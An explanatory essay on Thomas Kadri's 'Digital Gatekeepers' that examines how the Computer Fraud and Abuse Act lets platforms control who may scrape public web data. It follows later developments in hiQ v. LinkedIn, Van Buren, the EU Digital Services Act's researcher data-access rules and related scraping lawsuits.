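# Thomas Kadri's "Digital Gatekeepers": platform control over access to public data

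## How anti-hacking law gave platforms control over public web pages

In *Digital Gatekeepers* (Texas Law Review, April 2021), the law professor Thomas E. Kadri, then at the University of Georgia, examines the power of online platforms such as Facebook and LinkedIn to decide who may gather information from web pages that anyone can open. He traces much of that power to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal anti-hacking law. Kadri asks Congress to exclude publicly accessible websites from anti-hacking law, to require and protect interoperability (the ability of one service to work with another), and to regulate how people collect and use public data.

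### Why everything turns on the owner's consent

Congress passed the CFAA in 1984 to stop people from breaking into computers. The year before, President Ronald Reagan had watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who mistakes a Pentagon weapons system for a computer game and almost starts World War III, and he later asked his generals whether the plot was plausible. According to Kadri, the law at first covered only financial records on a narrow set of computers, and Congress then removed those limits one after another. Every US state and more than forty other countries now have similar laws. Kadri calls all of these cyber-trespass laws because they treat unwanted access to a computer like unwanted entry onto land.

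Section 1030(a)(2)(C), whose text is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, is the provision that matters for websites. A person violates it by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or going beyond the access allowed, and thereby obtaining information from a "protected computer". Someone who loads a page on a news site accesses a computer, and reading the page counts as obtaining information, since a 1986 Senate report included "mere observation of the data" in that term. The definition of a protected computer includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers practically every machine on the internet. An ordinary visit therefore meets every condition except being "without authorization", a phrase Congress never defined.

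A first offence under the law carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if, for example, the offender acted for commercial advantage or the information was worth more than $5,000. Private parties can also sue.

Kadri is very nearly right that authorization is the law's only meaningful constraint in practice. In a civil suit over copied web pages, the owner must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, although under the statute's text on govinfo, the reasonable cost of responding to an offence counts towards that sum. Laurent Sacharoff, a criminal-law scholar whom Kadri cites with approval, argues that courts have overlooked another limit, that defendants must know their access is unauthorised. But he acknowledged in 2020 that courts had shown no sign of narrowing the law on that ground.

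The owner of a website usually decides who is authorised to use it. Jennifer Granick, a former criminal defence lawyer, attacked this arrangement in a January 2013 essay prompted by the death of Aaron Swartz, a programmer whom federal prosecutors had charged under the CFAA. She wrote that authorisation is in the "eye of the beholder". Kadri finds two complaints in that phrase. The first is that the law is confusing, because courts have accepted so many conflicting signs of refusal that people cannot tell what will get them into trouble, while prosecutors and companies can pick whichever theory suits them. The second is about the power of owners, who can "unilaterally decide what is right and wrong" and then call on federal law to back them up.

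James Grimmelmann, a scholar of internet law, and Sacharoff reply that trespass by its nature depends on consent. Grimmelmann argues that asking whether the CFAA prohibits some act poses the question at the wrong level, because anything a person does with a computer could be authorised or unauthorised. If a prankster changes a headline on the Los Angeles Times website, that is vandalism, but an editor who changes it back is doing maintenance. Sacharoff finds the statutory words "perfectly comprehensible". He reads them as "keep off" or "stay out" and thinks the courts made them vague.

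If "without authorization" means "against the owner's wishes", the law is fairly clear, but owners keep the same power and the law is as one-sided as Granick thinks. Grimmelmann acknowledges this, writing that the CFAA's problem "was there all along". The remaining question is whether a website that shows its pages to everyone deserves the deference the law gives to a private house.

### What Kadri means by a gatekeeper

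Kadri calls the website owner's power a gatekeeper right. He takes the idea from property scholarship, where the right to exclude is also a right to include. A landowner can let one person in and turn the next away without giving a reason.

Kadri uses "gatekeeper" to mean a platform that is legally entitled to admit or exclude people who want information from its website. Other writers use the word differently. Danielle Citron applies it to companies that decide what content stays online. Antitrust lawyers and members of Congress apply it to firms that control access to a market, as Representative David Cicilline did at a hearing in July 2020 when he called four technology companies "gatekeepers to the digital economy". Rory Van Loo, another law professor, uses it for large platforms that government agencies press into policing other businesses.

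That entitlement does not depend on size or market share, so a small travel company with a website has it just as Facebook does. Kadri focuses on the big platforms because they are influential and have been especially aggressive in enforcing the entitlement, but several of the court cases that established it did not involve social media.

### Three kinds of notice

Property owners who want to rely on trespass law have to tell people that they are unwelcome. Kadri identifies three ways of doing this on land and finds that courts have accepted an online version of each. LinkedIn used all three online versions against hiQ, a data analytics company, in the dispute that Judge Berzon (2019) described in *HiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp*.

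| Kind of notice | On land | Online | LinkedIn against hiQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Shouting "Get off my lawn!" | A cease-and-desist letter | In May 2017 LinkedIn wrote to hiQ, demanding that it stop accessing and copying data |
| Constructive | A "No Entry" sign | A rule in the terms of service | LinkedIn's User Agreement, which hiQ had accepted, banned scraping and bots |
| Implicit | A fence | A technical barrier | LinkedIn ran systems to detect and block scrapers, and took measures against hiQ in particular |

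HiQ was scraping LinkedIn, which means it used automated programs to copy information from web pages into a structured form. It took names, job titles, work histories and skills from profiles that LinkedIn members had chosen to make public. LinkedIn used its gatekeeper right to exclude some bots and admit others. At the time, it was blocking about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, but it gave some bots, including Google's, express permission to enter.

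Constructive notice is the most troubling of the three for ordinary users, because courts that accept it generally do not require proof that the visitor knew the rule. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), a federal court in California accepted that someone could violate the CFAA by breaking a platform's rules against lying about age or identity, though it overturned the conviction on constitutional grounds. The Ninth Circuit, however, held in 2012 that violating a website's policies cannot by itself create CFAA liability. But a platform can turn constructive notice into actual notice by repeating the same policy in a letter, as Facebook did against the start-up Power Ventures.

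Terms of service and technical barriers can also restrict scraping independently of anti-hacking law. A company can sue for breach of contract without alleging hacking, and it can block a scraper's internet address without a court's approval. Kadri treats both mainly as triggers for the CFAA, because they let a platform communicate a refusal that criminal and tort law will then enforce. His remedy of narrowing the CFAA would not by itself cancel a contract or remove a block.

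### The blackacre principle

Kadri sees a rule in many CFAA decisions that he calls the blackacre principle, after the imaginary plot of land used in law teaching. Under this principle, a website owner who gives notice may exclude anyone for any reason, with the backing of criminal and tort law. The trial judge in the hiQ case likewise worried that LinkedIn's reading of the statute would let an owner revoke anyone's authorization at any time, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Ninth Circuit Rejects LinkedIn Efforts to Block Web Scraping*.

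The right to exclude people from physical land is less absolute. Roughly speaking, the more people an owner lets in, the harder it becomes to keep a particular person out. Civil rights law prohibits some reasons for exclusion. For shops, parks and shopping malls, states such as New York also require that someone personally notify the would-be trespasser, so a general sign is not enough. Many courts applied no such limits to websites, even those open to everyone.

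The comparison with shops would protect a visitor who breaks a rule in terms of service that she never read. It does much less for hiQ, because LinkedIn wrote to hiQ directly, and a person banned from a mall in writing has no right to enter. To win, hiQ needed a court to rule that nobody needs permission to visit a public web page.

### The older cases, and the two that broke with them

Earlier decisions, by contrast, had favored website owners. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), one student travel company had gathered prices from a rival's public website. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, upheld a preliminary injunction against the scraping. It observed that a plain statement on the homepage, "no scrapers may be used", would give fair warning, and advised owners of public websites to state what they forbade. A year later, in *Southwest Airlines v. Farechase*,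 a federal court in Texas let the airline pursue a CFAA claim against a company that had collected fares and flight times from its site. The airline's repeated warnings were enough to support the claim at that stage of the case.

HiQ sued LinkedIn first. Its products depended on the profiles. HiQ said one could predict which employees a competitor might poach, and another summarised the skills in a client's workforce. LinkedIn's staff had attended hiQ's conferences since 2015 and knew the business well, and LinkedIn later launched a similar product. The trial court granted hiQ a preliminary injunction, ordering LinkedIn to withdraw its letter and remove any technical barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the injunction in September 2019.

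LinkedIn had argued that it was protecting its members, more than 50 million of whom had at some point used a setting that stops the site from announcing changes to their profiles. Berzon gave this argument only a little weight. She pointed out that LinkedIn's own Recruiter product alerted recruiters to such changes without the member's knowledge.

HiQ's 2019 win was narrower than the excitement suggested. Because hiQ faced going out of business, the balance of hardship tipped sharply towards it, and it had to raise only "serious questions" on the law to get a preliminary injunction. According to the court's summary in Justia's *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2019), one such question was whether "without authorization" reaches only information for which a site generally requires permission, such as a password. LinkedIn relied on the CFAA as a defense. HiQ claimed that LinkedIn had interfered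 with its customer contracts, and LinkedIn answered that the CFAA overrode state-law claims of that kind. Judge Wallace agreed with the result but wrote separately to express concern about parties appealing from preliminary injunctions to learn an appeals court's view of the merits. Kadri reports the "serious question" wording accurately, but when he refers elsewhere to "the new hiQ rule", he makes the decision sound firmer than it was. The Supreme Court later sent the case back, which led to the Ninth Circuit's second *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022).

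In 2020, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. went further in *Sandvig v. Barr*. The plaintiffs included the computer scientists Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who wanted to test job-seeking websites for race and gender discrimination. They had not been charged with anything, but they conceded that the sites' terms forbade scraping and, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, asked the court to declare their research lawful in advance. In a first ruling in 2018, the court reasoned that scraping a public site is merely one way of using information the researchers were entitled to see. By 2020 it had adopted a broader theory, close to the Ninth Circuit's, which divides the internet into public sites that need no authorization and private sites that do. Under this theory, the CFAA applies only when someone gets past an authentication gate, a technical check such as a password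 that lets only certain people through.

The two decisions were remarkable given the earlier cases, as Kadri says, but the conflict with those cases is less direct than it seems. *EF Cultural* and *hiQ* were both rulings on preliminary injunctions, and *Farechase* decided only that the airline had alleged enough for its suit to proceed. *Sandvig* offered the clearest rule of the four, but it came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges. A scraper with customers across the country could not safely rely on any of these rulings in 2021.

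### Kadri's doubts, and his constitutional argument

Kadri has doubts about how the courts in *hiQ* and *Sandvig* read the statute, though he puts them mostly in a footnote. There he cites Sacharoff, who argues that the CFAA cannot support a distinction between public and private websites because Congress removed any such division when it amended the law. The text gives this argument some support. A neighbouring paragraph, section 1030(a)(3), covers access to a "nonpublic computer" of a federal agency, so Congress knew how to write that limit. The provision on obtaining information refers to "any protected computer" without requiring that it be nonpublic.

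The essay addresses Congress because, if the favourable rulings rest on a shaky reading of the statute, another court can reject that reading. Kadri would rather have the line written into the statute. He also thinks the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably requires the results in both cases, whatever the statute means. He develops that claim in a companion article, *Platforms as Blackacres* (2022), which opens with a journalist who would speak to him only anonymously, because the journalist's lawyer feared that describing his methods would amount to a confession.

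Kadri argues that anti-hacking law undermines core constitutional values by giving platforms unlimited discretion to stop people from reaching information that is already public. Because the First Amendment restrains the government and LinkedIn is a private company, he directs his criticism at the law, made by Congress and the courts, that backs LinkedIn's refusal. The legal scholar Noah Feldman, writing about the 2018 *Sandvig* ruling in BloombergQuint's *Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and a New Free Speech Ruling*, thought both of its main holdings were highly significant and possibly wrong, including the one that extended First Amendment "public forum" protection to platforms.

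Kadri would have courts recognise two kinds of online space. Cyber-trespass law would not apply to websites accessible to the general public, but it would protect privacy robustly everywhere else. Unlike the court in *Sandvig*, he does not treat a password as decisive, because he bases the distinction on how people actually communicate on a site. A platform that gives an account to practically anyone who asks may count as public even though every visitor has to log in.

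## Why Kadri objects to platforms choosing who may study them

Kadri argues that anti-hacking law lets platforms make what should be public decisions, such as which rivals may gather prices and who may study the platform. He compares this to letting a fox guard the henhouse, because platforms profit from the data and suffer when a study embarrasses them. Nobody reviews their choices, since under the blackacre principle an owner needs no reason to refuse access. He concludes that Congress should take this power back.

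Kadri objects to letting platforms decide who may study them because their interests conflict with making that choice well. He accepts that the law can sensibly leave some decisions to private companies, and he does not claim that platforms always choose badly, so an example of a platform blocking a scraper for a good reason does not answer his objection.

The last step needs more support than Kadri gives it. Property owners make self-interested choices that affect other people, and the law mostly lets them. He thinks platforms differ because the information is already public and a few companies hold so much of it. But he still has to show that someone else would decide better, and he would prefer that Congress decide, where he admits that paralysis "appears endemic".

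The conflict of interest is clearest when a platform blocks a competitor. LinkedIn's chief executive said the company hoped to "leverage all this extraordinary data", and by Kadri's account LinkedIn began developing services very similar to hiQ's before it blocked hiQ. Kadri also cites evidence that open price data helps shoppers. After Israel required grocery stores to share their prices in digital form, the economists Itai Ater and Oren Rigbi found that prices fell by around 5%, and that they fell further as more shoppers used comparison websites. But Israel compelled the stores to disclose their prices, which is a stronger measure than letting outsiders copy what a company has chosen to put online. Autoslash, a start-up that tracked rental-car prices, is a closer example. It reportedly saved its customers around 25% until the big rental agencies blocked it one by one, though Kadri acknowledges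 that this figure is anecdotal.

### Five studies, and where their data came from

Most of what the public knows about how platforms behave comes from the platforms or from outsiders who study them. Kadri gives five examples of what outsiders have found.

In 2016 Julia Angwin and Surya Mattu of ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported that Amazon's search results favoured the company's own products and concealed competitors' cheaper offers. In 2017 the data analyst Jonathan Albright studied Facebook activity and showed that the previous year's Russian disinformation campaign had been worse than the company admitted. The computer scientists Camila Souza Araújo, Wagner Meira Jr. and Virgilio Almeida compared the pictures that Google returned for "beautiful woman" and "ugly woman", and found that white women were over-represented in the first set and black women in the second. Benjamin Edelman,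 Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky of Harvard Business School found that Airbnb hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Abby Whitmarsh collected 28 days of posts from a self-described "revenge pornography" site and counted 378 showing women and 18 showing men.

Kadri writes that all five projects relied on scraping publicly accessible websites. That is plainly true of Whitmarsh, who put the word "scraped" in her title. It is at best half true of the Airbnb study, which was a field experiment. The researchers invented guests who differed only in their names, sent booking requests to real hosts and counted the replies. Copying listings could help them find hosts, but it could not produce the 16%. (Whether anti-hacking law should reach accounts under false names is a separate question, which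 belongs with Kadri's first reform.)

Albright's case fits the claim worst because he relied on access that Facebook provided and could end at any time, rather than defying a gatekeeper. He got the posts he studied from CrowdTangle, an analytics tool that Facebook owned and let outsiders use. Within days of his findings, the Washington Post reported that Facebook had taken down the data and thousands of posts.

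All five studies also reached the public while the anti-hacking law was in force. They are good evidence that outside research is worth protecting, but not that the law prevents it. To show that the law prevents research, Kadri needs evidence about studies that researchers never finished.

### Frightening researchers off

In 2010 Pete Warden published research on social networks drawn from 210 million public Facebook profiles. Facebook threatened to sue him for failing to get written permission first, and demanded that he delete the data. Sending such a threat costs a company very little, and Kadri points out that the company need not mention court decisions against its position, which the recipient has to pay a lawyer to find.

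Kadri cites two 2018 reports as wider evidence. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, interviewed security researchers, some of whom avoided certain kinds of work for fear of violating the CFAA. D. Victoria Baranetsky, writing in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, found several reporters who said on the record that legal worries about the CFAA had blocked their stories. The concern persists in Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, which holds that the cost of threatened litigation can deter researchers from entirely legal work.

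This evidence shows that deterrence happens, but not how often. We cannot work out from interviews with people who remember dropping a project what share of projects are dropped, or whether those projects would have found anything. It is also hard to generalise from security researchers, because much of their work is probing systems for flaws, which is very different from copying job adverts. A newsroom lawyer who advises against a story may have several laws in mind. Brookings lists contract and intellectual property law among those that can restrict access to data.

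In Kadri's favour, deterred research leaves hardly any trace, so the lack of a good count doesn't show that little research is deterred. The sensible conclusion is that the CFAA stops some valuable work, but nobody knows how much of it would go ahead if Congress narrowed the law.

### Picking the researchers

A platform that can block access to its data can also choose whom to let in. Kadri describes how Twitter sold access to its data and Facebook partnered with a handful of academics. Facebook's research website said that proposals should "align with our mission of building community and bringing the world closer together". Almost any study could fit that description, but Facebook decided which ones did. The company also expected academics who interviewed its employees to ask before using any quotation. Kadri refuses to do interviews on those terms.

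If platforms choose who may study them, Kadri expects them to favour researchers who are likely to be complimentary, and expects researchers to soften their work to keep their access. Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker, two political scientists he cites, similarly worry that a company acting as gatekeeper would be more likely to withhold data when the research might make it look bad.

Kadri's argument here is mostly about incentives. He does not identify a study that researchers skewed to please Facebook, and his best-documented complaint about the partnerships is that the promised data arrived late. But part of his argument does not depend on such a case. If readers cannot tell whether a favourable finding reflects the platform or the way the platform chose its researchers, they have less reason to trust it, even when the researchers were scrupulous. Kadri makes a similar point when he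 writes that perceptions of partiality, "justified or not", expose academics to charges of complicity.

### What platforms did after 2020

In October 2020 Facebook told researchers at New York University to shut down the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising, or face "enforcement action". The project's volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which it could do without suing anyone. The extension copied ads from the volunteers' own feeds, so a rule exempting public web pages from the CFAA would not obviously have helped.

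Platforms also reduced official access. Angwin, the journalist behind the Amazon investigation, wrote in 2023 that Facebook had disbanded the team overseeing CrowdTangle in 2021. According to Boutopoulou's *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026), Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, which let programs request data directly from the company, in 2023, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed CrowdTangle in 2024. A reply to Kadri in the same journal, *Storming Zuckerberg’s Castle*, had compared the platforms he describes to trolls who guard a bridge but do not charge a toll. X later began charging $5,000 a month or more for the level of access that researchers wanted.

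Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2025), in *Web scraping for research*, connect the closures to generative AI, which has made large collections of text much more valuable. They expect researchers to scrape more as a result. Companies that can pay have the option of buying data from social media monitoring firms. Tech Policy Press' *Why Commercial Tools Can Scrape Social Media But Researchers Can’t* describes an investigation of 21 such firms. The investigators, who posed as customers for part of the work, found packages costing about $500 to $8,000 a month. Many of the firms scraped their data or bought it from others who did, so scraping continued, with much of the data going to corporate clients.

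X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had published critical reports about hate speech on the platform. The suit, filed in July 2023, made claims under contract law and the CFAA. A federal judge in California dismissed it in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. The ruling gives researchers some reassurance, but the group had to defend itself for eight months before the case was dismissed.

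Meta's closure of CrowdTangle and X's price increases support Kadri's complaint that platforms choose their own overseers, but they fit less well with his emphasis on anti-hacking law. Neither company needed a statute to do this, and both could still do it if Congress adopted his reform of the CFAA. The reform would protect the fallback of collecting public pages without the platform's permission, which has become more important as the official routes have closed.

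### A legal right to the data

The European Union has tried a different remedy, requiring platforms to hand over data. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under Article 40(12), in force since 2023, researchers can get data that anyone can see on the service. Under Article 40(4), which took full effect in October 2025, they can apply through national regulators for data that is not public.

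X was the first company to lose a case under the Act. Pingen (2025) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that the European Commission fined it on 5 December 2025 for breaching several transparency duties. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) puts the part of the fine that concerned researchers at €40 million. Marsh is not a neutral observer, because he works for AlgorithmWatch, whose requests for data X had blocked, but the details come from the Commission's decision. For five months after the duty to give researchers access to data began, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It mentioned only three employees who handled requests, all part-time. It sometimes asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on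 another.

The right therefore existed in law but had little effect for about two years. The decision still goes remarkably far towards Kadri's position, and in one respect it goes further than his proposal. The Commission found that the ban on scraping in X's terms of service directly contradicts Article 40(12) when X applies it to eligible researchers. Kadri's proposed change to the CFAA would leave such a contract term in place. Marsh and Seiling also read the decision as allowing these researchers to scrape without asking X first. X might still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they qualify.

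X has agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to scrape it, the European Commission announced in *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan on 16 July 2026 and gave X until January 2027 to carry it out. A month earlier, the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because the arrangements for auditing it were weak.

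The list of companies that owe this duty is growing. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026 as a very large search engine. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds the label odd and explains that the Act has no separate category for AI services.

Of Kadri's five examples, Albright would probably have gained most from Article 40, since he wanted posts that Facebook had shown to the public and later removed from its tool. Whitmarsh would probably have gained nothing, because a niche website is unlikely to have 45 million European users. The Airbnb researchers needed hosts to answer invented guests, and the right to receive data under Article 40 does not include a right to run an experiment.

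Another objection, this one of principle, is that when a regulator must approve a project, the state partly decides who may study platforms, and academics may favour questions that officials recognise. The Act raises this concern because it grants access only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Fast Company Middle East complained in 2023 that only groups with official approval would get access, leaving journalists and civil society researchers exposed to legal risk.

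The Commission has since answered part of this complaint. In the X decision, it held that researchers seeking public data need not belong to an institution or live in the EU, and that systemic risk covers many fields and methods, including small qualitative studies. But researchers must still be independent of commercial interests, which could be difficult for a reporter at a for-profit newspaper. They must also use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks, and Marsh and Seiling note that the Commission has not settled how far that restricts what researchers publish.

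The objection seems to me much stronger for public data than for private data. Somebody has to check who receives a platform's private files because they may reveal things its users never meant to share, but a researcher needs no such check to read a page that anyone can open.

In Britain, a taskforce of researchers, regulators and funders concluded that no single route is enough. Boutopoulou, the lead author of its report, argues for combining clearer legal protection for scraping in the public interest, ways for people to donate their own platform data, and an independent body to handle data that platforms hold privately. On this view, researchers need both Kadri's remedy and the European one, because scraping lets them work without the platform's cooperation, but only a legal duty can make platforms share data they do not display.

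American senators have tried to combine the two in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. The bill began as a draft in 2021, and its sponsors introduced it in 2022 and again in June 2023 (Perrino, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*, 2023). Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Bill Cassidy, a Republican, reintroduced it on 1 December 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, 2025), and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The National Science Foundation would help vet projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would set privacy rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, researchers at US universities and non-profit organisations would get access to data, but not to direct messages, biometric data or precise locations.

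That part of the bill is open to the same objection as Europe's vetting. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* also credits the bill with a safe harbor (protection from legal liability) for research in the public interest. Coons has also drafted a separate safe harbor in a U.S. Senate amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. Its definition of covered information begins with "publicly available information", which Kadri wants to free from anti-hacking law.

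## The first reform: taking public websites out of anti-hacking law

Kadri first asks Congress to amend the CFAA so that it does not apply to publicly accessible websites. When Congress passed the law, only about 2,000 computers were on the internet and websites did not exist. The few people who ran those computers had good reason to want a legal power to keep strangers out. Kadri thinks that power makes much less sense for a page that its owner has made public.

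Kadri defines a website as publicly accessible if anyone can open it, or if it gives an account to anybody who supplies basic identifying information or pays a fee. A site is private only if it is selective about whom it admits.

### Kerr, Granick and Galbraith

Orin Kerr, a law professor, proposed the authentication-gate test that the courts in *hiQ* and *Sandvig* largely adopted. But he makes an exception for sites that accept any username and password, since such a password keeps nobody out. Kadri agrees with the exception on policy grounds and leaves aside whether the current statute supports it.

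The exception fits poorly with the wording Kerr proposed for the statute in January 2013, which would have covered people who "circumvent technological access barriers", because a free login is a technological barrier of a sort. Granick replied within days that the barrier must also "effectively control access to a computer, file, or data". Kerr later wrote that a website needs "virtual barriers" and that mere "virtual speed bumps" are not enough, which brings him close to her position. Christine Galbraith, another legal scholar, had instead proposed in 2004 that anyone who visits a site merely to obtain "information on public display" should have immunity, meaning information available to the public without a fee.

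Kadri prefers Granick's and Galbraith's versions because they make it clearer that a site open to everyone stays outside the CFAA even if it has a password. But neither quite matches his own definition. Galbraith's version leaves out anything behind a paywall, which Kadri would include.

A later ruling exposed a problem with Granick's wording. The federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects technical measures that "effectively" control access to copyrighted works. In 2026 a federal judge in New York applied those words to a system that blocks bots but lets human readers through. A judge who read Granick's text the same way could bring a public page back under the CFAA as soon as its owner installed a bot filter. Galbraith's approach avoids this because it depends on whether the information is on display, not on the kind of barrier in front of it. Congress would do better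 to start from Galbraith's text and drop the condition about fees.

### Excluding people by code and by law

Under all these proposals, a site could use code to slow or block a scraper, but nobody would go to prison or pay damages for obtaining what the site shows to everyone else.

Kadri explains the difference with examples from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. A landowner can keep people out by building a fence, which is self-help, but a novelist cannot post a guard at every photocopier, so she depends on copyright law. The two kinds of exclusion sometimes go together, since a fence also helps the landowner sue for trespass, but they don't have to. Whether the law should back up a barrier is a political choice, and Kadri thinks it should not do so for public websites.

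*The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* argues against limiting the CFAA to code-based barriers. It says lawyers who favor this limit treat software as if it occurred naturally, even though companies design it. The paper argues that if the law gives force to a password, it should give the same force to a cease-and-desist letter.

That is a good objection to a rule based on technology alone. It is weaker against Kadri's proposal, which does not give every password legal force. On a site that admits practically everyone, he would deny legal effect to both the login and the letter, because the owner is using them to single out people it dislikes.

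### Six hard cases

The table applies the definition to cases where separating open pages from password-protected ones leaves the answer in doubt. Kadri discusses the first two cases, and the answers for the rest follow from his definition or from views he endorses.

| Case | Public? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A paper on SSRN, an academic archive with a free login | Yes | Anyone who signs up can read any paper |
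| An article behind a paywall | Yes | Anyone who pays can read it, though Galbraith's immunity would not apply |
| A profile shown only to a site's members | Usually | Practically anyone can become a member |
| A page visible only to friends | No | The person who posted it chooses the readers |
| An account under a false name | Depends on the page | The lie does not change who else can see it |
| A page whose owner has blocked the visitor's internet address | Yes | The page remains open to everyone else |

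The members-only profile is the most uncomfortable of these cases. LinkedIn has more than a billion members, so a profile that all of them can open is hardly confidential. Still, a person who hides her profile from search engines has chosen to limit her audience, and the CFAA would not protect that choice. She would have to rely on the privacy law that Kadri also wants Congress to pass.

Kadri refers to people who provide "basic identifying information", which leaves it unclear whether the reform covers people who give false names. The more natural reading is that the phrase describes how a site admits people in general, so the Airbnb researchers would not have broken anti-hacking law by inventing guests. A platform could argue, however, that someone who lies has not provided any identifying information. Even the more natural reading would not protect someone who used a false name to get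 a stranger to accept a friend request, because the page behind that request is private.

In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), a federal court in California let a CFAA claim proceed against 3Taps, which had switched internet addresses after Craigslist blocked its old ones and sent it a letter. Kerr considers such blocks too weak to close an open website. Under Kadri's amendment, Craigslist could still block 3Taps but could not use the CFAA against it for evading the block.

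### What courts and prosecutors have done since

In June 2021, soon after Kadri's essay appeared, the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. By six votes to three, the Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the question as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate can be closed only by technology or also by a contract or policy.

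The Court then told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider *hiQ*. In April 2022 Judge Berzon reached the same result, reasoning that a public website has no gates to raise or lower. The case was still at the preliminary stage, so she again found that hiQ had raised serious questions. A federal court in Delaware later took a similar approach when Air Canada sued Seats.aero, a tool that scrapes airline sites for flights people can book with points. *Authorization as Authentication in Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* recounts that the court refused a preliminary injunction because a violation depends on whether there is a "gate".

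These decisions give Kadri much of what he wanted for pages without a login, but they help readers of SSRN papers little because the Ninth Circuit used passwords as its main example of restricted access.

Federal prosecutors have also pulled back. Zhao (2023) describes how they had gradually moved from charging sophisticated hackers to charging less serious conduct, such as password theft and unlocking mobile phones. In May 2022 the Justice Department told them not to charge people for good-faith security research or for merely breaking a website's terms of service, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites. But under the policy, a clear cease-and-desist letter that the recipient has understood can end a person's authorisation. HiQ received such a letter. The policy does not bind private companies, which bring most suits over scraping, and a later attorney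 general can withdraw it.

Congress has not adopted Kadri's amendment. In October 2020, a few months before his essay, it widened the CFAA to cover voting systems.

### Contracts and servers

The most serious objection to the reform is that platforms can exclude scrapers without the CFAA, and the end of the hiQ case supports it. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping. According to Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (2022), the judge did not hold hiQ liable for the breach because LinkedIn might have known about the scraping as early as October 2014, and a jury could have decided that LinkedIn had given up its right to object.

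The companies settled a month later, so no jury heard the case. In the *Stip. & Prop. Consent Judgment & Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted that it could be liable under the CFAA, both for its data collection and for using fake accounts to reach password-protected pages, though these concessions do not bind anyone else. Although hiQ had won the best-known ruling in favour of scraping public pages, the injunction bars it from scraping LinkedIn whether or not it is logged in. Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022) points out that the injunction makes no express distinction between public and private pages.

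A contract binds only people who agree to it, so scrapers can sometimes avoid being bound by a platform's terms. In January 2024 Edward Chen, the judge who had ruled on hiQ's contract, decided *Meta v. Bright Data* in favour of Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells web data. He found that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had logged in to scrape them. A platform can redraft its terms to cover logged-out visitors, but it would still have to show that those visitors had agreed.

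Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit against Bright Data. X's users own the copyright in their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup held that federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, X's attempt to use state law to control copying that copyright law leaves to the users. The ruling came from one trial judge, and it protects a scraper best when the platform is trying to control other people's writing.

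X's suit also included trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property and, in these cases, servers. In 2000 eBay used it to get an injunction against Bidder's Edge, whose bots made up to about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* that a computer system's owner must show damage to the system or interference with how it works. Alsup found that X had not alleged enough harm, but he let it seek permission to amend its complaint. This tort is a much smaller threat to research than the CFAA, because a professor who copies a few thousand pages will rarely slow down a large platform.

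LinkedIn has continued to sue, bringing a case in October 2025 against ProAPIs, a start-up it accused of creating millions of fake accounts to scrape members' data. According to iTnews' *LinkedIn sues alleged data scrapers that use millions of fake site accounts*, the defendants had accepted terms forbidding this when they opened their accounts. Bloomberg Law's *LinkedIn Strikes Deal to Settle Scraping Battle With Startup* (2026) reported that the two sides reached an agreement in principle in February 2026. A California judge has since finalised what appears to be the same agreement. Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations* describes an order that permanently bars two software companies from LinkedIn and requires them to destroy the data they took.

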